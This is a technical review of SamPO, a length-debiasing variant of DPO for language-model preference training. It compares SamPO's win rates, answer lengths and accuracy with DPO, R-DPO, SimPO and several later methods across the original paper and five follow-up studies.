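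On Tulu2, DPO lengthened the average answer by 110 tokens and SamPO by 77, so about 70 percent of the lengthening remained after SamPO equalized the token counts. Length reliance appears to explain the smaller part of the lengthening. The rest may come from length bias in the data, the policy drifting into unfamiliar lengths, or useful detail. R-DPO brought answers below their original length, but its length-controlled win rate was 1.6 points lower than DPO's. SamPO beat DPO by 2.6 points on the length-controlled win rate and by 1.1 points on the ordinary win rate, so more than half of the 2.6-point lead depends on the length correction.

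Llama3 was different because DPO didn't make it more verbose, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the model's earlier preference training. SamPO still raised the ordinary win rate from DPO's 23.34 to 28.97, so most of its advantage must come from something other than preventing longer answers. The average answer lengths of R-DPO, SimPO and both versions of SamPO were within two tokens of one another, so length can't explain the differences between their scores either. SamPO and SimPO were practically tied, since their length-controlled win rates differ by 0.7 points and Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.4 for the win rates of comparable Llama3 models.

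Most of the differences in accuracy on Llama3 come from IFEval, where DPO scored 51.80, SamPO 57.03, SimPO 60.43 and Iterative SamPO 60.55. R-DPO scored 46.76, below the starting model's 49.40. A hybrid that combines DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses scored 65.83. Its average accuracy of 65.22 almost matched Iterative SamPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was only 20.62.

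The paper's abstract claims improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO. The upper figure compares Iterative SamPO with plain DPO on Llama3, so it reflects both down-sampling and updates to the reference model. The gain is 9.6 points over Iterative DPO, which also updates the reference model, and 8.8 points when neither method updates it. The corresponding gains on Tulu2 are 3.3 and 2.6 points, and updating the reference model did not improve SamPO's length-controlled win rate there.

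### How fair the baselines were

Lu and colleagues trained SimPO for one epoch with $\beta = 2.5$ and SamPO for three epochs with $\beta = 0.1$. They explain that SimPO's performance collapsed with three epochs and a $\beta$ of 0.1, but such a small value doesn't suit a reward built on averages. In the paper's ablations on Llama3, SamPO trained for one epoch with its usual $\beta$ of 0.1 scored 29.06 on the length-controlled win rate and 61.94 on accuracy, below SimPO's 31.29 and 64.06. SamPO overtook SimPO on the win rate only with $\beta = 0.01$, and its accuracy stayed lower. SamPO's narrow lead in the main table may therefore come from longer training.

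The learning rate also matters for SimPO. Lu and colleagues list a single rate for each model, $4 \times 10^{-7}$ for Llama3 and $10^{-6}$ for Tulu2. Meng and colleagues, using another dataset, trained Llama3 with SimPO at several rates. Their length-controlled win rate was 38.8 at $4 \times 10^{-7}$ and 53.7 at $10^{-6}$, but the higher rate also cut the GSM8K score from the original 78.5 to 57.4. This could explain SimPO's results in the table. The low rate would have limited its win rate on Llama3 while protecting its accuracy, and the higher rate may have contributed to the fall in GSM8K on Tulu2 from 40.56 to 29.57. However, the target gap also differed, and no experiment separates its effect from that of the learning rate.

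Lu and colleagues also tested the public SimPO version of Llama3. Its length-controlled win rate of 43.42 was well above Iterative SamPO's 35.14, but its accuracy of 60.53 was slightly below the starting model's. They describe this as a "seesaw" between chat quality and other abilities. The comparison doesn't show which method is better, because the two models were trained on different data. For SimPO, Meng and colleagues had Llama3 write five new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as the training pair. Junrulu's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-Iterative-SamPO* lists the ordinary UltraFeedback pairs as the training data for the released SamPO model.

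The choice of data can matter more than the choice of loss. DPO scored 40.3 on Llama3 in Meng and colleagues' experiments, which used regenerated responses and tuned settings, compared with 23.20 in Lu and colleagues' table. When Meng and colleagues ranked the responses with a stronger reward model, DPO's score rose to 48.2. The claimed 12-point gain is therefore measured against a DPO baseline that had barely improved on the starting model, although DPO can improve that model greatly under other conditions.

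The experiments used $\alpha = 0.01$ for R-DPO on every model and dataset. This penalty was probably too strong on Tulu2, where answers became shorter than before training, and probably too weak on the short summaries of TL;DR. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a difference of ten tokens shifts the margin by only 0.1, whereas the values of 0.2 and 0.5 that Park and colleagues compared on TL;DR shift it by 2 and 5. Better tuning might not have changed the ranking, however. Meng and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$ and three of $\beta$, and their best R-DPO models scored between 0.6 points below and 2.3 points above DPO across four setups.

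### Dialogue and summaries

Lu and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues (HH-RLHF) and on TL;DR. They fine-tuned it on the chosen responses for one epoch, then applied each method for another. GPT-4 compared each resulting model's answers to 256 test prompts with the fine-tuned model's answers, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. With so few prompts, the standard error of each win rate is roughly three percentage points.

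| Method | Win rate: HH-RLHF | Win rate: TL;DR | Tokens: HH-RLHF | Tokens: TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.49 | 60.98 | 250.07 | 53.80 |
| Iterative DPO | 53.46 | 73.58 | 253.99 | 66.65 |
| R-DPO | 68.95 | 58.13 | 246.28 | 47.34 |
| SimPO | 78.91 | 33.33 | 14.77 | 31.90 |
| SamPO | 82.80 | 65.71 | 112.95 | 69.52 |
| Iterative SamPO | 79.05 | 73.58 | 137.55 | 49.54 |

SamPO reduced length most clearly in the dialogues, where its answers were less than half as long as DPO's and GPT-4 preferred them more often. The difference in length might have been larger if Lu and colleagues had not capped answers at 256 tokens. The DPO and R-DPO models averaged close to 250 tokens, which implies that they usually reached the cap.

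SimPO's result shows that the win rate on these dialogues is a weak measure of answer quality. The SimPO model's answers averaged fewer than 15 tokens and still won 78.91 percent of comparisons. It answered only "Sure!" where the dataset's preferred reply was an offer to provide links. Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 favors such replies because it has to choose one of two answers. The hybrid of DPO and fine-tuning had the highest win rate, 86.12 percent, with answers averaging 41 tokens. Much of a model's success on this test may therefore come from keeping its answers short.

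On TL;DR, SamPO's summaries were 29 percent longer than DPO's, the opposite of the method's aim. Chosen and rejected summaries differ by less than three tokens on average, so length reliance had little net effect to begin with, but that doesn't explain why SamPO's were longer. Iterative SamPO produced shorter summaries than DPO and had a higher win rate. That win rate equals Iterative DPO's, which suggests that updating the reference model produced most of the gain in quality, while down-sampling may have kept the summaries shorter. Each of these results comes from a single run, and plain SamPO's lead of 4.7 points over DPO could be due to chance.

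SimPO did badly on the summaries, where leaving out too much is easier to detect. In one example, the writer of a post says that some recurring dreams about a former schoolmate are not sexual, but SimPO's summary begins with "recurring sexual dreams".

### Human evaluation of a 72-billion-parameter model

In the largest experiment, humans judged the answers instead of GPT-4. Lu and colleagues used SamPO to train a fine-tuned model built on Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B for one epoch on about 480,000 preference samples, then compared it with the starting model and a DPO version. Thirty annotators marked answers to between 500 and 1,000 difficult test items in each of three areas, with several annotators checking each item. The figures are percentages of acceptable answers.

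| | Reading comprehension | Logical reasoning | Role-play | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.25 | 69.52 | 59.12 | 69.96 |
| DPO | 85.33 | 73.25 | 57.41 | 72.00 |
| SamPO | 87.50 | 83.57 | 63.61 | 78.23 |

Chance in the choice of test items could explain SamPO's 2-point lead over DPO in reading comprehension, but not its 10-point lead in logical reasoning. The annotators marked each answer only as incorrect or acceptable, so a concise answer and a rambling one scored the same if both were right. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a finer evaluation would be more accurate. They report no answer lengths for these models and did not include R-DPO or SimPO. The study is therefore evidence that SamPO can improve correctness in a large model, but it does not test whether the improvement is related to verbosity.

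## What later studies found when they tested SamPO

At least five later studies test SamPO, and each also introduces its own method. This gives the researchers a reason to tune their own method carefully and run older ones on standard settings. They have no such reason to favor either SamPO or DPO, so each study's comparison of those two is more trustworthy than its comparison of SamPO with the new method.

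### Six models trained on UltraFeedback

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, September 2024) reported the earliest of these tests. Its method, LD-DPO, gives the extra tokens at the end of the longer response a reduced weight between 0 and 1. The researchers trained two versions of each of three model families on UltraFeedback for one epoch: a base version that they had first fine-tuned on conversations, and the developer's instruction-tuned version. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the average answer length in tokens in parentheses.

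| Model | Start | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 6.56 (220) | 6.70 (266) | 7.64 (198) | 7.31 (246) | 8.80 (259) | 10.37 (208) |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 23.46 (452) | 25.52 (487) | 26.27 (461) | 26.38 (471) | 26.09 (484) | 28.20 (449) |
| Llama3-8B, base | 8.40 (167) | 12.58 (235) | 12.15 (155) | 9.96 (194) | 14.62 (200) | 16.82 (144) |
| Llama3-8B, instruct | 38.28 (326) | 40.21 (393) | 41.07 (318) | 39.14 (374) | 40.77 (368) | 44.00 (308) |
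| Qwen2-7B, base | 7.62 (173) | 10.20 (204) | 8.79 (168) | 12.08 (181) | 10.89 (187) | 12.14 (155) |
| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 34.09 (373) | 35.63 (437) | 38.85 (365) | 35.10 (430) | 37.05 (399) | 40.88 (356) |

SamPO scored 0.6 to 2.1 points higher than DPO with all six models. Any one of these differences could be chance, but if the two methods were equally good, SamPO would score higher with all six only about once in 64 tries. Its answers were also shorter than DPO's with every model. On average, DPO added 52 tokens to the starting model's answers and SamPO added 31, so about 60 percent of the lengthening remained. That is close to the 70 percent that remained in Lu and colleagues' own experiment on Tulu2.

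The advantage did not carry over to MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores answers to 80 questions. SamPO scored below DPO with four of the six models, and its answers were longer than DPO's with two of them.

LD-DPO's lead over SamPO deserves less weight. Liu and colleagues tried ten values for how much LD-DPO counts the extra tokens and identified the best one for each model, but they list a single setting for each of the other methods.

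They also argue mathematically that DPO is sensitive to length, but the effect they derive cancels during training. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each whole response and find that the derivative grows as that probability shrinks. By this argument, DPO should react more strongly to long responses, because their probabilities are tiny. But training adjusts the model's weights, and by the chain rule the gradient for the weights multiplies each derivative by the probability of the response, which removes the effect. This leaves the ordinary DPO gradient, which length affects through the number of token gradients and through the margin.

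### Adding SamPO to DPO and to SimPO

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler correction called POET, which cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one before training. Combined with DPO, this amounts to LD-DPO with zero weight on the extra tokens. POET uses as many tokens from each pair as SamPO does, but takes them from the beginning of each response. The comparison uses a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2. AlpacaEval 2 measures length in characters.

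| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.9 | 10.6 | 1,569 |
| DPO with SamPO | 22.4 | 15.6 | 1,319 |
| DPO with POET | 24.7 | 17.7 | 1,401 |
| SimPO | 20.0 | 18.0 | 1,777 |
| SimPO with SamPO | 19.6 | 17.6 | 1,789 |
| SimPO with POET | 24.2 | 23.7 | 1,939 |

The 9.5-point gain over DPO is much larger than any Liu and colleagues measured. The ordinary win rate also rose, even though the answers became shorter and the judge tends to favor long ones, so the length correction cannot explain the whole improvement. The starting model's answers averaged 931 characters, so 61 percent of DPO's lengthening remained. In Meng and colleagues' tests, averaging the token ratios had also improved DPO on a Mistral base model.

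Adding SamPO to SimPO changed almost nothing, because SimPO already averages over tokens. The average of a random sample has the same expected value as the average of the whole response, so sampling adds noise without changing SimPO's expected margin. (This assumes that Xiao and colleagues divide by the number of sampled tokens.) Lu and colleagues' experiments left open whether leaving out random tokens helps in itself, as dropout can. It brought no benefit with SimPO, where it added noise without changing the balance between the two responses, so SamPO's improvement over DPO probably comes from the equal token counts.

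Another experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Cutting both responses to half their length, which preserves the imbalance, raised DPO's score somewhat, to 17.2. Cutting them to equal lengths and then halving them raised it much further, to 24.9.

It is less clear whether the beginning of a response deserves priority. Xiao and colleagues argue that early tokens matter most because mistakes there affect everything that follows, but POET's 2.3-point lead over SamPO on 805 prompts could be chance. Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the extra tokens some weight than by ignoring them. Their instruction-tuned models did best when those tokens kept between 30 and 60 percent of their weight.

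Li and colleagues compared SamPO with OTPO, their token-weighting method. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model on TL;DR, and GPT-4o compared 256 of its summaries with the base model's. SamPO had the highest win rate of the existing methods, but OTPO's was 8.6 points higher, which is only about twice the standard error of the difference with 256 summaries. OTPO also had the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with two Llama models and two training datasets. Both methods give the two responses in a pair the same total weight, so OTPO's leads suggest that which tokens count matters as well as how many.

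### Labels from human annotators

The ratings in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, instead used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 human annotators made 30,847 choices between responses, excluding ties. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the annotators chose the longer one 73 percent of the time. BA-DPO adds a term to the reward margin in such pairs, as R-DPO does, but learns the term's size from the labels. Ferrara and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and on Llama-3.1-8B.

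| Method | 0.5B: tokens | 0.5B: held-out gap | 0.5B: KL | 8B: tokens | 8B: held-out gap | 8B: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 288.6 | – | – | 309.7 | – | – |
| DPO | 384.5 | 0.126 | 0.033 | 378.2 | 0.095 | 0.018 |
| SamPO | 420.9 | 0.088 | 0.044 | 382.8 | 0.061 | 0.022 |
| R-DPO | 310.8 | −0.040 | 0.035 | 317.4 | −0.038 | 0.020 |
| BA-DPO (one bias term for all annotators) | 341.3 | 0.019 | 0.033 | 343.9 | 0.034 | 0.018 |

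On the small model, SamPO's answers were 36 tokens longer than DPO's, far more than variation between seeds can explain. The true difference may be larger, because Ferrara and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens. SamPO's longer answers did not score higher on a separate reward model (−0.76, compared with −0.66 for DPO). On the larger model, the two methods' answers were about the same length.

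The held-out gap measures how much a policy's implicit reward depends on length. Ferrara and colleagues used the implicit rewards to predict the annotators' choices on pairs held out of training, then took the accuracy on pairs with a clear difference in length and subtracted the accuracy on all other pairs. In a related run of the small model, DPO predicted 64.0 percent of the choices on pairs with a clear length difference and 52.1 percent on the others, a gap of 0.119. Because 52.1 percent is barely better than guessing, the model had learned little besides a preference for length that helped it predict choices. A gap near zero means length no longer helps the prediction, and a negative gap means the reward works against the annotators' preference for longer answers.

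By this measure, R-DPO overcorrected at a penalty of $\alpha = 0.005$. It removed 77 percent of DPO's lengthening on the small model and 89 percent on the larger one, but its implicit reward then leaned towards the shorter response. At 0.02, which Ferrara and colleagues describe as the published value, the small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half their starting length. Liu and colleagues used 0.05 on UltraFeedback, and their answers ended up close to the starting length, so a penalty that works on one dataset can shorten answers far too much on another.

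SamPO's gap was about a third smaller than DPO's, so its implicit reward seems to have depended less on length, even though its answers did not get shorter. The comparison is imperfect because Ferrara and colleagues computed the implicit reward from all tokens for every method, while SamPO trains on a reward computed from sampled tokens.

A second experiment shows that SamPO does little to correct biased labels in general. Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to responses and simulated annotators who favored certain names. Before preference training, the small model chose a woman's name with a probability of 0.50. DPO raised this to 0.96 and SamPO to 0.94. SamPO was not designed for this task, but the result is an example of a bias in the labels that equalizing token counts does not remove.

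### Pairs in which the rejected response is longer

Yamamoto and Kawahara tested SamPO on preference data in which the rejected response, rather than the chosen one, was usually longer. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about the stories in QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, so that it could answer questions without seeing the stories. For preference training, the chosen response was a reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own answer to the same question. The rejected response was longer in 98.1 percent of the multiple-choice pairs and 99.5 percent of the free-text pairs, and on average it was 2 to 3.5 times as long as the chosen one. These proportions resemble those in Lu and colleagues' "short" subset.

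| Method | Accuracy, best checkpoint | Accuracy, end of training | Words per answer, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.21 | – | 28 |
| DPO | 56.01 | 54.64 | 15 |
| SamPO | 57.32 | 57.32 | 2 |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.17 | 57.98 | 382 |

SamPO scored 1.11 points above the starting model, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one seed, and the results of style-debiased DPO had a standard deviation of 1.75 across three seeds. Accuracy over the course of training is more informative. DPO lost accuracy towards the end, whereas all four SamPO checkpoints scored above the starting model. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that SamPO limits the damage when rejected responses are consistently longer.

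About two thirds of the rejected answers in these data were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style, so both DPO and SamPO trained the model away from correct answers. Style-debiased DPO reverses the preference in those pairs, and its higher score suggests that those pairs were a bigger problem than length.

The SamPO-trained model's answers shrank to the two words "Answer: X", where X is the letter of an option. Yamamoto and Kawahara suggest that SamPO no longer pushes down the probability of a long rejected response in proportion to its length, which leaves only the pull towards the chosen response. In their account, the model would then gain nothing by giving reasons and would settle on the shortest answer that fits the required format. They call this explanation untested, and there are reasons to doubt it. SamPO still pushes down as many tokens as it pushes up,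 and the chosen answers in the multiple-choice pairs averaged 61 words, including the reasoning. Training on the same data with KTO, a method that scores responses individually and doesn't equalize token counts, also led to two-word answers. Every chosen multiple-choice response ends with the same closing line, so training may have reinforced that line more than the varied reasoning before it, but this is also a guess.

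### Why answers grew in some tests and shrank in others

SamPO equalizes token counts but doesn't change the preference labels, so a model can still learn to write more if the preferred responses are usually longer. The outside tests that report lengths are consistent with this. After training with SamPO, models wrote longer answers than the starting model on UltraFeedback and MultiPref, where the chosen responses tend to be longer than the rejected ones, and shorter answers on QuALITY, where the chosen responses are almost always shorter.

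How SamPO compares with DPO depends on how much of the change in length came from the token imbalance. Removing the imbalance eliminated roughly 40 percent of the lengthening on UltraFeedback but none on MultiPref. R-DPO and BA-DPO, which both account for the annotators' preference in the margin, did shorten the answers on MultiPref, so the lengthening there seems to come mainly from the labels.

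This doesn't explain why SamPO went further than DPO in both directions, with longer answers on the small MultiPref model and shorter ones on QuALITY. I can offer two explanations, both conjecture. The first is that SamPO drifts further from the reference model. The KL column in the MultiPref table measures this drift as the average token ratio on the policy's own answers, and SamPO's was about a third larger than DPO's on the small model and a fifth larger on the 8B model. Because SamPO counts only part of the longer response, the policy may have to move further to reach the same margin, much as it would with a smaller $\beta$. It would then move further toward what the labels favor, whether that is longer or shorter answers. But R-DPO also drifted slightly more than DPO and still kept its answers short, and the change in style could have caused the larger drift rather than resulted from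 it.

The other explanation is that the methods weight gradients differently. When token ratios are positive, a pair with a longer chosen response gets more weight under SamPO than under DPO, and less under R-DPO than under DPO. This would match the order of answer lengths on MultiPref, where SamPO's were longest and R-DPO's shortest. The explanation requires positive token ratios, but Ferrara and colleagues do not report their sign. The extra weight must also have a larger effect than SamPO's reduction in upward token gradients. Recording the ratios and weights during training, sorted by length difference, would show whether this explanation is correct.

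### Recent scores for R-DPO and SimPO, and the use of SamPO

Of the studies covered here, the 2024 study by Liu and colleagues has the most direct outside comparison of R-DPO with SimPO. R-DPO had the higher length-controlled win rate on four of their six models and gave shorter answers on all six. Of the two 2026 studies, Ferrara and colleagues tested R-DPO but not SimPO, and Yamamoto and Kawahara tested neither.

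SimPO's scores in that study probably understate what it can do. On the Llama3-8B base model, Liu and colleagues measured 9.96 for SimPO and 12.58 for DPO. Xiao and colleagues trained the same base model on UltraFeedback with the settings that Meng and colleagues recommend, and measured 28.0 for SimPO and 16.9 for DPO. But on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, DPO scored higher, 18.6 to 13.5. Because the results of two similar experiments differ this much, a general ranking of R-DPO, SimPO and SamPO would not mean much.

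On the available evidence, SamPO is used mainly as a research baseline. None of the five later studies made it part of its own recommended method. In 2026, Yamamoto and Kawahara still had to add SamPO to the widely used training library TRL themselves. They released their code after checking that it reproduced TRL's log-probabilities exactly with the sampling switched off. The three released models in Junrulu's Hugging Face collection come from the original project, though developers may also use SamPO in models whose training they do not describe.
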